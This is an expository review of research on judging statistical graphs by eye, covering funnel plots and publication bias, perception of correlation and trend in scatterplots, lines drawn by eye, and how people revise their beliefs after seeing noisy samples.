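A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies. If journals or researchers leave unfavourable results unpublished, the combined estimate will be too optimistic. Reviewers look for this publication bias in a funnel plot, which has one point per study. *Core concepts in statistics and research methods. Part 5* (2025) explains how to build one. The estimated effect goes on the horizontal axis and the standard error on the vertical axis, with the most precise studies at the top. Estimates from small studies vary more by chance, so the points should spread out symmetrically towards the bottom. A gap in one lower corner suggests that small studies with unfavourable results are missing.

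Egger's test is the usual formal alternative to judging a funnel plot by eye. The analyst divides each effect by its standard error, regresses the result on 1 divided by the standard error, and tests whether the intercept is zero. If small and large studies estimate the same effect on average, the line should pass through the origin. A nonzero intercept means that estimates shift as studies get smaller.

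Norma Terrin, Christopher Schmid and Joseph Lau tested in 2005 whether researchers could recognise publication bias in funnel plots. *The case of the misleading funnel plot* (Lau, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2006) gives the researchers' accuracy as 53%, which is close to guessing.

The 53% figure does not show that a formal test would have done much better. If half the plots came from biased literatures, a test with a 5% false positive rate and 20% power would be right on 57.5% of the plots. The 53% figure also does not separate false positives from missed bias.

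Simmonds (2015), in *Quantifying the risk of error when interpreting funnel plots*, examined how much information such plots contain. He did not test viewers, but simulated two rules that imitate what they might do. One counts the studies on each side in the lower half of the funnel and takes the difference. The other, the asymmetry distance, uses how far the studies lie from the centre line, C:

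asymmetry distance = |Σ (θᵢ − C)| / Σ |θᵢ − C|

where θᵢ is the effect in study i. The result is 0 if the two sides balance and 1 if every study in the lower half is on the same side.

With ten studies in all, a common number in medicine, the counting rule could reject symmetry at the 5% level only if all five of the smallest studies were on one side. If each study were equally likely to fall on either side, three in eight unbiased plots would have a split of four to one or worse, so a reviewer who found such a split suspicious would often be wrong. Even an asymmetry distance of 1 occurred by chance in more than 5% of the simulated plots with ten or fewer studies.

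Egger's test reached 50% power only when publication bias was extreme or there were many studies, for example more than 50. Power fell further when the true effects differed between studies, and it fell much more for Egger's test than for the asymmetry distance. Simmonds notes that inspecting the plot may be preferable in that case, but still recommends formal tests in general because they control false positives. His simulations support this recommendation only indirectly, because they show that asymmetry often arises by chance but not how much asymmetry reviewers need to see before they report bias.

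A reviewer can judge the shape of a funnel plot correctly and still be wrong about its cause, a problem that neither a better viewer nor a larger sample would remove. Sterne, Sutton and colleagues (2011), in *Recommendations for examining and interpreting funnel plot asymmetry in meta-analyses*, warn against equating asymmetry with publication bias. Small trials may, for instance, recruit the patients most likely to benefit, and so find larger effects even if every trial is published.

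Reviewers can check whether a funnel plot looks unusual by showing it in a lineup with null plots. The software guide *Conducting visual inference with funnel plots using R package metaviz* explains that, by default, the null plots include as much variation between studies as the real data appear to have. Viewers therefore cannot pick out the real plot just because its studies disagree. The lineup controls false positives for asymmetry but cannot show what caused the asymmetry.

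Reviewers often have too few studies to judge a funnel plot by eye or with Egger's test. *Publication bias in pharmacogenetics of adverse reaction to antiseizure drugs* (2022) examined 22 funnel plots. Two reviewers initially agreed on 64% of them, and the final judgment was inconclusive for 14. Egger's test was usable for nine and significant for one. In *Efficacy and safety of pulsed radiofrequency combined with nerve block* (2026), a meta-analysis of a treatment for neck-related nerve pain, the funnel plot of five studies looked asymmetric, but Egger's test gave a p-value of 0.612. The paper rightly concluded that publication bias could not be ruled in or out.

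### Why viewers judge some graphs better than others

Expertise does not explain why economists did so much better than behaviour analysts. Lay viewers of the regression discontinuity graphs had a false positive rate of about 5%, slightly below the economists' 8%. In the autocorrelation study, graduate students with relevant training had AUCs of 0.77 and 0.69, almost the same as the online workers'.

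A more likely explanation is how well the graph displays the noise. Small bins leave many averages on each side of the threshold, so a viewer can compare a possible jump with the ordinary differences between neighbouring points. Larger bins remove much of that scatter, which may be why they led to more false positives. Autocorrelation makes scatter a poor guide even when every observation is visible, because neighbouring points resemble one another while the averages of whole phases vary more than the scatter suggests. In a funnel plot, the expected scatter changes with height, and there may be only five points in the part that matters.

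The economists had easier data in this respect because Korting and colleagues simulated independent errors. They checked the simulations with lineups and could not pick out the real data for eight of the 11 papers. They could for the other three, apparently because the real errors had a different structure. In one of those three papers, the horizontal axis was time and successive outcomes were positively correlated, as in the behaviour analysts' charts.

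The 8% false positive rate for regression discontinuity plots may therefore not apply to graphs that show an outcome before and after a policy's starting date. Researchers could test this by adding autocorrelation to the same 11 kinds of data and showing the graphs to new viewers. If false positives rose as they did with the AB graphs, the good results for regression discontinuity plots would depend on independent errors. If the rate stayed near 8%, the larger number of points or the narrower question about a jump at the threshold would better explain those results.

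## Judging correlation and trend by eye

Changing hours to minutes or widening the axes of a scatterplot moves its points on the screen but does not change the correlation coefficient r. A viewer, however, has only the picture to judge from. Researchers have mostly studied these judgments with plain scatterplots, in which they can vary the correlation, the noise and the number of points separately.

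### The size and shape of the cloud

In 1982, William Cleveland, Persi Diaconis and Robert McGill asked people to rate how strongly the two variables in a scatterplot were associated. They varied the correlation and, separately, the range of the axes, so that the points either filled the frame or sat in a small part of it. As the neuroscientist Dehaene (2025), in *La perception des tendances et des courbes*, recounts, people gave higher ratings when wider axes made the cloud more compact, although r was the same. Their ratings also rose slowly at low correlations and fast at high ones, roughly following the curve

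1 − √(1 − r²)

which is 0.08 when r is 0.4 and 0.40 when r is 0.8. Doubling the correlation makes the predicted rating almost five times as high.

Dehaene suggests that both results come from judging the cloud of points as if it were an object. An ellipse around the points covers (π/4) × √(1 − r²) of the rectangle that encloses it, so it gets thinner as the correlation rises. Wider axes also shrink it relative to the frame of the plot. A viewer who takes a small area as a sign of strong correlation would therefore judge the correlation to be stronger in both cases.

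Taken literally, this account predicts a very large effect of scale. Doubling the range of both axes cuts the covered area to a quarter, which would make a plot with an r of 0.8 look like a full-sized plot with an r of 0.99. If people judged only by shape, meaning the ratio of the cloud's width to its length, scale would have no effect, because that ratio stays the same when both axes change together. So size must matter, but perhaps not in simple proportion to area.

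Rensink (2016), in *The nature of correlation perception in scatterplots*, proposes instead that people judge correlation from entropy, a measure of how unpredictably the points are spread. This is hard to distinguish from the area account because the entropy of a normally distributed cloud is the logarithm of the ellipse's area plus a constant, so both accounts rank any pair of such clouds in the same order.

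In *Correlation Estimates as Perceptual Judgments*, people's estimates closely followed a third formula, 1 − aXᵇ, where X is the average distance of the points from a central line and a and b are constants. This held for people with different levels of statistical training. *Estimating correlations from scatterplots* found that people who knew statistics gave higher estimates and used more of the scale, but the slope of the cloud and the presence of a regression line affected their estimates as much as other people's.

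### The smallest noticeable difference

A rating scale requires people to turn an impression into a number, and two people with the same impression may choose different numbers. Rensink and Baldridge (2010), in *The Perception of Correlation in Scatterplots*, avoided this by showing 20 observers two scatterplots of 100 points side by side and asking which had the higher correlation. The difference started at 0.1. The computer reduced it by 0.01 after each correct answer and increased it by 0.03 after each mistake, so it settled where the observer was right 75% of the time. This is the just-noticeable difference, or JND. Averaged over the observers, it fell almost in a straight line as the correlation rose:

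JND = k × (1/b − r)

Here r is the average correlation of the two plots, k is 0.24 and b is 0.907. At an r of 0.5, the JND is 0.24 × (1.103 − 0.5), or about 0.14, so observers could tell 0.43 from 0.57 three times out of four. At an r of 0.9, the JND is only about 0.05. The equation resembles Weber's law, by which the smallest noticeable change in a weight is a fixed fraction of the weight. For scatterplots, the JND is a fixed fraction of the distance between r and 1.103, a point just beyond perfect correlation.

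A computer that calculated r would have made no mistakes at these differences, because the researchers had set every plot's correlation to within 0.005 of its target. If the observers' errors on the two plots were independent and normal, the JNDs imply an error per plot of about 0.15 at an r of 0.5 and 0.05 at 0.9. By comparison, the standard error of a correlation is about (1 − r²)/√n, which for 100 points is 0.075 at an r of 0.5 and 0.019 at 0.9. Sampling error would be as large as the observers' error with only about 25 points at 0.5 and 14 at 0.9. A viewer who draws a conclusion about the population from a plot is subject to both the visual error and the sampling error.

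Sampling error also shrinks as the correlation rises, so the JND may fall as much because of the plots as because of human vision. *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026) supports this with a trained model that compares pairs of plots as images. In tests with 100 simulated participants, the model's JND also fell steadily as the correlation increased.

Rensink and Baldridge measured perceived strength too, by having observers adjust a plot until its correlation looked halfway between those of two others. The plot that looked halfway between 0 and 1 had an r of about 0.74. If every JND is an equal step in perceived correlation, adding up the steps from 0 to r gives

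perceived correlation = ln(1 − br) / ln(1 − b)

With b set to 0.875, the value that best fitted these adjustments, the predicted perceived correlation is 0.28 for an r of 0.5 and 0.09 for an r of 0.2. These observers saw an r of 0.74 as the midpoint, but the curve from the 1982 study gives 0.33 there instead of 0.5, so the simple area account does not fit their answers well.

The two tasks gave nearly the same b, 0.907 and 0.875, which is good evidence that they measure one underlying ability. The evidence from individuals is weaker, because across all 20 observers the b from one task did not correlate with the b from the other. The correlation was 0.73 among the ten most consistent observers and 0.97 among the five most consistent, but five is a very small sample.

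*Beyond Weber's Law* (Kay and Heer, 2015) objects to fitting Weber's law to averages. Averaging removes the differences between people, so a close fit is little evidence that the law predicts any one person's answers well. Kay and Heer reanalysed data from Lane Harrison and colleagues, who had run a similar task online with 1,687 people and nine kinds of chart. When Kay and Heer fitted a straight line to the individual just-noticeable differences (JNDs), the spread around it narrowed as the JNDs approached zero, and the line could even predict negative JNDs. A straight line fitted the logarithms of the JNDs better.

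The two versions predict nearly the same average performance over most of the range. Kay and Heer's rough conversion of Rensink and Baldridge's data gives a JND of e^(−1 − 2r), which is 0.20 at an r of 0.3 and 0.07 at 0.8. The original equation gives 0.19 and 0.07. The two versions differ more near 0 and 1, which Harrison's data don't reach. Rensink and Baldridge tested correlations down to zero, and their averages stayed close to the straight line, so Kay and Heer's case is stronger for individuals than for averages. Kay and Heer also found that people differ relatively little from one another when they read scatterplots.

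### Trend judgements and the t statistic

Judging whether a trend goes up or down is simpler than judging its strength. In *Can humans perform mental regression on a graph?*, Dehaene and Ciccione (2021) asked people to judge the direction of trends in graphs shown for as little as a tenth of a second. Dehaene (2025) reports in *Mécanismes cérébraux de la correspondance entre le nombre et l’espace* that accuracy rose with the slope and the number of points and fell with the noise, and that the t statistic of the plotted data accounted for all three effects.

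In *Trend judgment as a perceptual building block of graphicacy and mathematics*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and colleagues (2023) repeated the test online with 3,943 adults. The plots had 6, 18, 38 or 66 points, so √(n − 2), the factor in the formula for t, was 2, 4, 6 or 8. Adding the noise and the number of points to t did not significantly improve the prediction of average answers. Both had tiny but detectable effects when the analysis allowed for differences between participants. The plots showed only white dots on black, so nothing encouraged viewers to apply prior beliefs about the variables or to interpret a trend as causal.

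The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to each person's answers and used its steepness as an index of sensitivity. The median was 1.26. For a person with that index and no leaning towards either answer, the probability of answering "increasing" is

1 / (1 + e^(−1.26 × t))

The plot of exercise and sleep for 30 adults has a t of 2.31, so a typical viewer would answer "increasing" 95% of the time. With 15 adults and the same r of 0.40, t is 1.57 and she would give that answer 88% of the time. More points make her answer more reliable, so she does not go by the tilt alone. But 95% of participants had an index between 0.20 and 3.18. A viewer at the bottom of that range would be right about the 30 adults only 61% of the time, and a viewer at the top would almost always be right.

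People's judgments can follow t without any knowledge of statistics. The t statistic is the slope divided by its standard error, and any process that pools many imprecise impressions of position will tend to do better when there is less scatter and when there are more points. Ciccione and colleagues found the same dependence on t among 27 French six-year-olds who had not encountered graphs at school, and among 87 Himba people in Namibia, most of whom had little or no schooling. The Himba participants' median index was 0.32, equivalent to 68% for the plot of 30 adults.

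Baboons can also learn to judge the trend in a scatterplot. Ciccione, Dighiero-Brecht and colleagues (2025), in *Can non-human primates extract the linear trend from a noisy scatterplot?*, trained baboons to match rising and falling straight lines with two symbols and then gave them scatterplots. At first the baboons transferred little of what they had learned, but with practice they performed well above chance, and the t statistic predicted their accuracy. They did poorly with only six points, perhaps because so few dots do not look like one object.

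The up-or-down task measures sensitivity but leaves out the decision involved in a significance test. Participants could not answer that there was no trend, so the results do not show how large t must be before a person believes there is one. Participants also did not have to say how steep the trend was.

### Lines drawn by eye

*The Neural Bases of Graphical Perception* proposes that the brain first groups the dots in a scatterplot into an object and finds its main axis, and only then interprets the axis as a relation between two variables. If so, the line people draw through the dots should differ from the one a statistician usually calculates.

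Ordinary least squares, the standard method, finds the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. Its slope is r × s_y/s_x, where s_x and s_y are the standard deviations of the two variables. As *Fitting Lines to Data Sets in the Plane* explains, predicting x from y instead gives a different line, unless all the points lie exactly on one line. The main axis of the cloud, called the principal axis, lies between the two. It minimises the squared perpendicular distances, as does Deming regression when it treats the errors in x and y as equally large. With d for s_y² − s_x², its slope is

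(d + √(d² + 4r²s_x²s_y²)) / (2r × s_x × s_y)

If exercise and sleep both have a standard deviation of 1 and r is 0.40, the least-squares line for predicting sleep from exercise has a slope of 0.40, the principal axis has a slope of 1, and the line for predicting exercise from sleep has a slope of 2.5. These differences can surprise even mathematicians. In *Straight Line Through Data*, Nick Trefethen describes fitting a line to 1,000 points scattered symmetrically about the diagonal. He expected a line at 45 degrees, but least squares gave a much shallower one, and the mathematician friends he showed it to could not see why.

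In 1981, Frederick Mosteller and colleagues gave graduate and postdoctoral students four scatterplots and a transparent sheet with a straight line etched across it, and told them to place the line by eye for estimating y from x. Least squares is the appropriate method for this task, but the students tended to choose slopes near that of the principal axis.

Dehaene and Ciccione found the same when they flashed a scatterplot on a screen and then had people adjust a line. They had generated the data with noise in y only, so least squares was the right method. People made the slopes too steep, especially when the data were noisier, as they would if they were fitting the principal axis. The same happened when participants continued the trend by placing a single dot, so the result does not depend on tilting a line.

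Robinson, Howard and VanderPlas (2022), in *Eye Fitting Straight Lines in the Modern Era*, recreated Mosteller's four plots and let 35 volunteers draw lines freely with a mouse. The 131 drawn lines were again closer to the principal axis than to the least-squares line, most clearly when the data were noisy. Dehaene notes that the researchers tested only four relationships, although the result was clear in all four.

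Those four plots also had strong correlations, so the choice of line made little practical difference. In one of the noisier plots, the true slope was 0.66. With x spread evenly over its range, the principal axis would have a slope of about 0.72, an error of 9%. The correlation for the 30 adults was much weaker, and the principal axis would be too steep for prediction by a factor of two and a half. For a person who exercised two standard deviations more than average, least squares would predict sleep 0.8 standard deviations above average, while the principal axis would predict 2.0.

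The principal axis also depends on the proportions of the graph, unlike the least squares estimate. Suppose a designer halves the height of the sleep plot. The principal axis then has a slope of 0.25 on the screen, which converts back to 0.50 standard deviations of sleep per standard deviation of exercise, instead of 1. The least squares slope still converts back to 0.40. If viewers follow the principal axis they see on the screen, they should predict less extra sleep from the flatter graph, even though the data are identical.

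A line steeper than the least-squares fit can be closer to the underlying relation between two variables when both contain measurement error, because least squares then gives too shallow a slope. If the analyst wants that relation, a form of Deming regression may be the better choice, but the right form depends on the sizes of the two errors, which a viewer cannot read off the plot.

Outliers also affect how people judge trends by eye. Ciccione, Dehaene and Dehaene (2022), in *Outlier Detection and Rejection in Scatterplots*, showed people plots of 18 points, up to four of which came from a different line. Participants who did not know this gave the outliers full weight, as a principal-axis fit does. Those told to ignore outliers reduced their influence but did not remove it. Outliers less than about 2.4 standard deviations from the main line strongly influenced judgments whatever the instructions.

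This qualifies the finding of Majumder and colleagues that viewers had much more power than a t-test on contaminated data. Their viewers picked the steepest of several plots rather than estimating a slope, so they could succeed even if the stray points affected how steep each plot looked. The sleep time of 17 hours in the earlier example is also a far more obvious error, more than eight standard deviations too high.

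Analysts often have to decide whether to accept a fitted line already drawn on a plot. *Beware of Validation by Eye* (Braun, Chang and colleagues, 2024) found that people were less accurate at this than at fitting a line themselves. An analyst checking a line by eye might therefore do better to hide it, draw her own and compare the two, though hers will probably be somewhat steeper.

### Recognising a significant scatterplot

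Fisher, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *A randomized trial in a massive online open course*, asked 2,039 statistics students which scatterplots in a random set showed a relationship significant at the 0.05 level. The students correctly classified 47.4% of the significant plots and 74.6% of the non-significant plots.

These results correspond to a signal detection sensitivity of about 0.6, roughly half that of Ana and Ben in the earlier example. The criterion is about 0.36, so the students leaned towards answering "not significant". Their low sensitivity also contributed to their misses, since equally cautious viewers with Ana's sensitivity would have detected about 57% of the significant plots, with fewer false positives.

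Seeing which way a cloud tilts is a different skill from judging whether t has passed a particular value. The poor result therefore need not contradict the trend experiments, in which a typical viewer would get the direction right about 93% of the time at a t of 2, close to the usual threshold for significance. With 100 points, a correlation of about 0.20 is significant. On Rensink and Baldridge's curve, its perceived strength is only 0.09, and they cite earlier work in which people saw essentially no correlation below 0.2. With 30 points, a correlation must reach about 0.36 to be significant. To classify both plots correctly, a student has to know how much the threshold falls as the number of points grows, and has to judge the larger sample significant even though its cloud looks almost shapeless.

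The percentages also depend on which plots the researchers chose. A plot with a p-value of 0.04 looks almost the same as one with a p-value of 0.06, so anyone would seem unskilled on a set with many such plots. The t-test scores 100% by definition, because its result is used as the correct answer. The trial therefore measures how well people can reproduce the test's results more than how well they can tell real relationships from chance.

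Students who repeated the survey recognised more of the significant plots but did not get better at classifying the non-significant ones. This is what one would expect if they had learned that weak-looking correlations can be significant.

### Straight lines and curves

With real data, the viewer may also have to decide whether the trend is straight. A more flexible curve always fits the plotted points at least as well, so she cannot decide by closeness of fit alone. Suppose the true relation is a straight line and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. A curve through all 30 points would have no error on those points, but its root-mean-square error on new observations at the same values of x would be about 1.41, compared with about 1.03 for a fitted straight line.

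Bayesian model comparison favours simpler curves for a related reason. A model that can produce many shapes has to spread its probability over more possible datasets, so it gives less to each. The Bayesian information criterion, a common approximation, applies a penalty of ln(n) for each extra parameter, where n is the number of data points. Under this criterion, adding a bend to a straight line is justified only if the bend's t statistic exceeds about 1.8 with 30 points or 2.4 with 300.

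*Function estimation* tested whether people share this preference by asking them to draw the function they thought had generated a scatterplot. Rational Bayesian reasoners would be expected to favour simple functions, but the visual system may bias people towards more complex ones. Pursuit's *Can you accurately read a graph?*, an article about a study in which 180 psychology students did a similar task, explains that people with statistical training may assume a straight line by default, while the brain tends to join nearby points into curves and contours. A viewer who joins points this way will treat noise as structure. Averaging the drawings can hide this, because many people's wiggles cancel out and leave a nearly straight line, so researchers need to analyse each person's drawing separately.

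Preferring a straight line can lead viewers to extrapolate inaccurately. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, asked 521 people to continue linear and exponential trends by pointing or by giving a number. People continued the linear trends precisely and with little bias, but they underestimated exponential growth when the data were noisy.

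Noise can cause such an error. Suppose an epidemic grows by 10% a day from 100 cases. Over the first ten days, the exponential curve stays within about 12 cases of the best straight line, so day-to-day variation of that size could easily hide the bend. By day 20, the curve reaches 673 cases and the line only 405. A Bayesian calculation that gave both shapes equal prior odds might also favor the line on the first ten days' data, which would lead to much the same mistake. A viewer who knows that infections multiply can do better than either, but her advantage comes from that knowledge, since the points barely distinguish the two shapes.

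## How people revise beliefs after seeing a noisy sample

A viewer who knows that infections multiply can read a noisy epidemic chart better than she could from the points alone, but her knowledge can also be wrong. She has to decide how far a sample should change her mind. Hullman and Gelman expect people to revise their beliefs too little after seeing a large sample, which is called conservatism, and too much after seeing a small one. They attribute both tendencies to a model by three economists, but the model implies only conservatism.

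### Non-belief in the law of large numbers

By the law of large numbers, the share of heads in a long run of coin flips gets very close to the coin's true rate. *A Model of Non-Belief in the Law of Large Numbers* (Benjamin, Rabin and Raymond, 2014) starts from a 1972 experiment in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people do not expect this. The median participant gave a fair coin about a one-in-five chance of landing heads 45% to 55% of the time, whether there were 10, 100 or 1,000 flips. The right answer is about one in four for 10 flips and near certainty for 1,000.

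The model describes an imaginary non-believer called Barney. He knows the coin's rate, θ, but thinks that each sample follows a rate of its own, β, which varies at random around θ:

β ~ Beta(θψ, (1 − θ)ψ)

The parameter ψ sets how close β stays to θ, so a small ψ means strong disbelief. Benjamin and colleagues estimate from earlier experiments that it lies between 7 and 15. The number of heads Barney expects then follows a beta-binomial distribution, the same one that corrects the p-values of lineups. In both cases the observations share a source of variation, which more observations cannot average out. From the variance of that distribution, N flips are worth roughly

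N × (ψ + 1) / (N + ψ)

ordinary flips to Barney. If ψ is 10, one flip counts as one, 30 flips count as about 8, and no sample counts as more than 11.

Suppose a coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time, Barney thinks the two rates equally likely, and the true rate is 60%. After an unlimited number of flips, a Bayesian agent would be certain of this. Barney would be only 69% sure, which is as sure as the agent would be after six heads and four tails. If he had started with odds of more than 2.25 to 1 in favour of 40%, he would go on thinking 40% more likely forever. His error matters less when the two possible rates are far apart. If they were 80% and 20%, he would become 99.98% sure of the true one.

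After a single flip, Barney infers exactly what the Bayesian agent does, and after more flips he infers too little on average. His inferences therefore don't explain why people would be expected to overreact to small samples. One possible explanation is the "law of small numbers", Rabin's term, from a separate model, for people's tendency to exaggerate how closely a small sample resembles its population.

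There is also direct evidence of overreaction. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, gave 500 people one clue at a time about which of two equally likely states was true, and varied the strength of the clue over 16 levels. People were too confident after clues that justified a probability below about 64%, and not confident enough after stronger ones. On average they acted as if a clue's strength were

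0.88 × S^0.76

where S is the log odds that the clue justifies. By this formula, a clue that justifies 51% moves people to about 52%, nearly double the proper change, while one that justifies 90% moves them only to about 83%.

These participants saw stated probabilities instead of graphs, and a weak clue is not the same as a small sample, since seven points close to a steep line can be strong evidence. Augenblick and colleagues also found that people underreact to the number of clues they receive. Bordalo et al. note in *How People Use Statistics* that people underreact to evidence in some problems and overreact in others, even when they have all the numbers they need to apply Bayes' rule. Psychologists and economists have no agreed explanation for these reversals.

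Hullman and Gelman conclude from conservatism that analysis software should show smaller samples more often. During a long query on a huge database, for example, the software should keep showing partial results instead of one early result and a notice at the end. Smaller samples help because, with ψ at 10, Barney treats a single sample of 1,000 flips as if it were about 11 flips, but treats ten separate samples of 100 as about 10 flips each, or 100 in total. The gain depends on his updating after every sample. Benjamin and colleagues point out that someone may plan to treat each piece of news separately but later lump it all together, and so still infer very little. And if people overreact to weak evidence, a stream of small samples could make them revise their beliefs too much.

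### Perceived sample size

In *A Bayesian Cognition Approach to Improve Data Visualization*, Kim, Walls and colleagues (2019) used viewers' perceived sample sizes to measure conservatism, as in the sleep histogram example. One of their charts showed survey answers from 158 women in the technology industry, 27 of whom (17%) said that their mental health often affected their work.

Suppose a viewer expects 30% of women to say yes, and is as sure of it as if she had already asked 20 women and 6 had said yes. Her prior is then equivalent to 6 yeses and 14 noes. Adding the survey's 27 yeses and 131 noes gives 33 yeses and 145 noes, so by Bayes' rule her new best guess should be 18.5%. But suppose she answers 21%, with a range of uncertainty that corresponds to 13 yeses and 48 noes. Subtracting her prior leaves 7 yeses and 34 noes, so her perceived sample size is 41, although the survey included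 158 women.

The researchers estimate these perceived sample sizes by fitting a beta distribution to each viewer's best guess and stated uncertainty, so the measure depends heavily on how wide a range she gives. A viewer whose best guess matches the survey exactly gets a low perceived sample size if she says she is unsure.

In the main comparison, 800 online workers saw either the technology survey of 158 women or a chart of dementia among 750,000 residents of assisted living centres. The median perceived sample sizes were 41 and 52, respectively. When Kim and colleagues swapped the sample sizes between the two topics, people who saw the large sample were again far too uncertain, so the topic was not the cause.

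Barney's formula fits these medians well. With ψ at 51, it converts a sample size of 158 to an effective sample size of 39, and 750,000 to 52. But 51 is far above the range of 7 to 15 from the earlier experiments, so these viewers had a much milder form of Barney's disbelief.

The methods for recording beliefs explain some of the gap between 52 and 750,000. In one of the four, viewers placed 100 balls in bins five percentage points wide. Putting every ball in one bin expressed the precision of a sample of about 1,200 people at most. In another, viewers stated the probability that the true share lay within a quarter of their best guess. With a best guess of 42%, an answer of 99% corresponds to a sample of only about 150 people. The other two methods asked for five guesses, and a viewer who gave the same guess all five times, perhaps because she was certain, was scored as if she knew nothing.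 Kim and colleagues checked how much such cases mattered and found similar results with all four methods. Hardly anyone could have expressed the right answer for 750,000 people within these limits, but most viewers stayed well below them.

The chart may have contributed too. It used the same grid of icons for both samples, with each icon standing for 600 residents in the larger one, so the larger sample did not look 5,000 times as large. In a further experiment, an animation of how the result could vary by chance raised the median perceived size of the large sample from 216 with a static chart to 734, still about a thousandth of the true number. The measure also depends heavily on procedure. The median for a static chart was 52 in the earlier experiment but 216 in this one, where half of the viewers had not stated a prior and the researchers gave them an average one.

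### Disbelief or distrust

A viewer may have a good reason to treat a sample of 750,000 people as if it had only 52. Bayes' rule, as these studies apply it, assumes that the sample is random and the figures are reported honestly. She might instead think that such surveys are typically off by 7 percentage points because of bad questions or unrepresentative respondents. If the reported share is 42%, she should then treat a survey of 158 people as about as informative as a perfect random sample of 38, and a survey of 750,000 as about as informative as one of 50. Her perceived sample sizes would be close to the medians above, even though she had made no mistake about sampling error.

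Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that their model is mathematically nearly the same as a model of someone unsure what the evidence means. They doubt that distrust is the main cause, because people usually worry too little about how a sample was selected. They also give the example of statistics on how often car batteries fail, which buyers have little reason to doubt but still do not ask for.

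*Bayesian-Assisted Inference from Visualized Data* (Kim, Kayongo and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with 4,800 people which suggests that people stick too closely to their prior beliefs partly because they distrust the data. The experiment used samples of 158 and 5,208 on two topics, dementia and opposition to late abortion. The dementia figures came from a national health agency and the abortion figures from a media outlet. A separate group had rated the abortion dataset the most likely of six to have been manipulated. More people stuck too closely to their prior beliefs on abortion than on dementia.

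Some participants also saw a recommended belief, calculated from their own prior using Bayes' rule. This brought their answers closer to the recommendation for three of the four datasets, but not reliably for the fourth, the large abortion sample. The software did the calculation, so difficulty with arithmetic can't explain that exception.

The experiment also distinguished people's best guesses from their confidence. The most common result was a best guess within two percentage points of the Bayesian answer. Confidence was further off, and most people stayed more uncertain than they should have been. About 30% were too sure after the sample of 158, compared with fewer than 17% after the sample of 5,208. Hullman and Gelman expect a difference in this direction, although 158 is not a very small sample.

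### Correlations that contradict a prior

With scatterplots, people sometimes follow the data too closely. In *A Bayesian cognition approach for belief updating of correlation judgement* (2020), Karduni, Markant and colleagues had people tilt a line to show the relationship they expected between two variables, such as exercise and body weight, and then widen a cone around it to cover the plausible alternatives. Participants then saw a sample and set the line and cone again. The researchers compared the new settings with three benchmarks: a Bayesian agent with the participant's prior, a Bayesian agent with a flat prior, and the participant's unchanged prior.

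In an experiment with 212 people and samples of about 100 points, the flat-prior agent came closest to people's best guesses. But the priors mostly agreed with the samples, which made the benchmarks hard to tell apart. Karduni and colleagues therefore ran another experiment with 267 people, in which the software drew 10 or 100 points from a process whose correlation was either 0.25 or 1.0 away from what each person expected.

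Suppose someone expects a correlation of 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and sees a sample with a correlation of −0.4. A Bayesian agent with the same prior would move to about −0.25 if the sample had 100 points, but only to about 0.24 if it had 10. A Bayesian agent with a flat prior would end up near −0.4 in both cases. Across the experiment, people's answers were closer to the flat-prior agent's, so they gave their own priors less weight than Bayes' rule required. But when the display drew a cone of uncertainty around the fitted line, the two agents predicted people's answers about equally well.

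The researchers recognise that participants may have been less sure of their priors than their cones suggested. If the standard deviation in the example were really 0.4, the right answer after 100 points would be about −0.36, and a person who followed the data would be nearly correct.

In the first of these experiments, when the sample agreed with what people expected, their beliefs stayed closest to the unchanged prior. Under the updating theory, agreement should have made them more certain, but their certainty rose less than either agent's, which is evidence against the theory as a description of what people do.

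### People against two Bayesian agents

Koonchanok and colleagues scored answers against the process that generated the data rather than against Bayes' rule, so people could score higher than the agents. In their first experiment, 222 participants each judged 24 relationships, of which six were positive, six were negative and 12 were close to zero. Participants saw one sample for each relationship, with eight samples of each size (7, 15 and 30 points), shown as scatterplots, bar charts or icon arrays.

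The table gives errors in the estimated slope as a percentage of the range from −1 to 1, so one percentage point is 0.02. The last column shows how much the error grows if the sample correlation differs by 1 from the average correlation the process produces.

| | Average error | Spread of errors | Effect of sample deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | −1.4 | 13.9 | 14.3 |
| Agent with the participant's prior | −1.0 | 9.8 | 18.8 |
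| Agent with a flat prior | 0.3 | 4.2 | 31.4 |

Participants were the least accurate overall. The average errors are all small because overestimates and underestimates cancel out, so the spread better measures how far off individual answers were. The agent with the flat prior was the most accurate, which means the participants' priors generally reduced accuracy, even when an agent used them correctly.

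Extreme samples misled participants the least. If the flat-prior agent gives the data full weight, dividing the last column by 31.4 gives weights of about 0.60 for the agent with the participant's prior and 0.46 for the participants. Participants therefore revised their beliefs less than Bayes' rule prescribes, the opposite of what Karduni and colleagues found. Differences in procedure could explain this. Koonchanok and colleagues warned participants that small samples could be noisy, showed each sample beside the participant's prior, and told them they could adjust as much or as little as they liked.

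Participants gave larger samples more weight. The effect of a sample's deviation on their errors was 9.4 with 7 points, 13.3 with 15 and 20.2 with 30. If the flat-prior agent's effect was about the same at every sample size, participants gave the samples weights of 0.30, 0.42 and 0.64. An agent whose prior counted as much as 16 data points would give them weights of 0.30, 0.48 and 0.65. These results show no sign that people's best guesses overreact to very small samples.

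Confidence was a different matter. Koonchanok and colleagues report that participants were 33 points too sure of the slope, on a scale where 100 points is a standard deviation of 0.6. The agent with their priors was 25 points too sure, and the flat-prior agent was 9 points too unsure. (The formula in the paper would reverse these signs. But adding a prior to the same data normally makes a belief narrower, so the agent with the prior should be the surer of the two, as the text has it.)

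The standard for these scores is questionable. It is the average uncertainty that the crowd workers expressed when they supplied the "true" relationships, and it stays the same however many points a participant sees, so a participant who rightly becomes surer after 30 points can move away from it. Comparing participants with the agent that had the same prior and data is fairer, and they were still surer than that agent, by about 0.05 in the standard deviation of the slope. In the other studies, people were too uncertain after hundreds or thousands of observations. Together, these results fit the expectation about small and large samples for confidence, but not for best guesses.

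### The crossover at a deviation of 0.2

When a sample matched its process exactly, the agent with the participant's prior came 2.1 times as close to the truth as the participants did, and the flat-prior agent came 3.8 times as close. The agents lost this advantage as samples deviated more from the process. At a deviation of 0.2 in the correlation, participants came as close to the truth as the agent with their priors and three times as close as the flat-prior agent. At 0.4, they came 1.7 times as close as the agent with their priors and 4.0 times as close as the flat-prior agent. About 41% of the samples deviated by at least 0.2, and 14% by at least 0.4.

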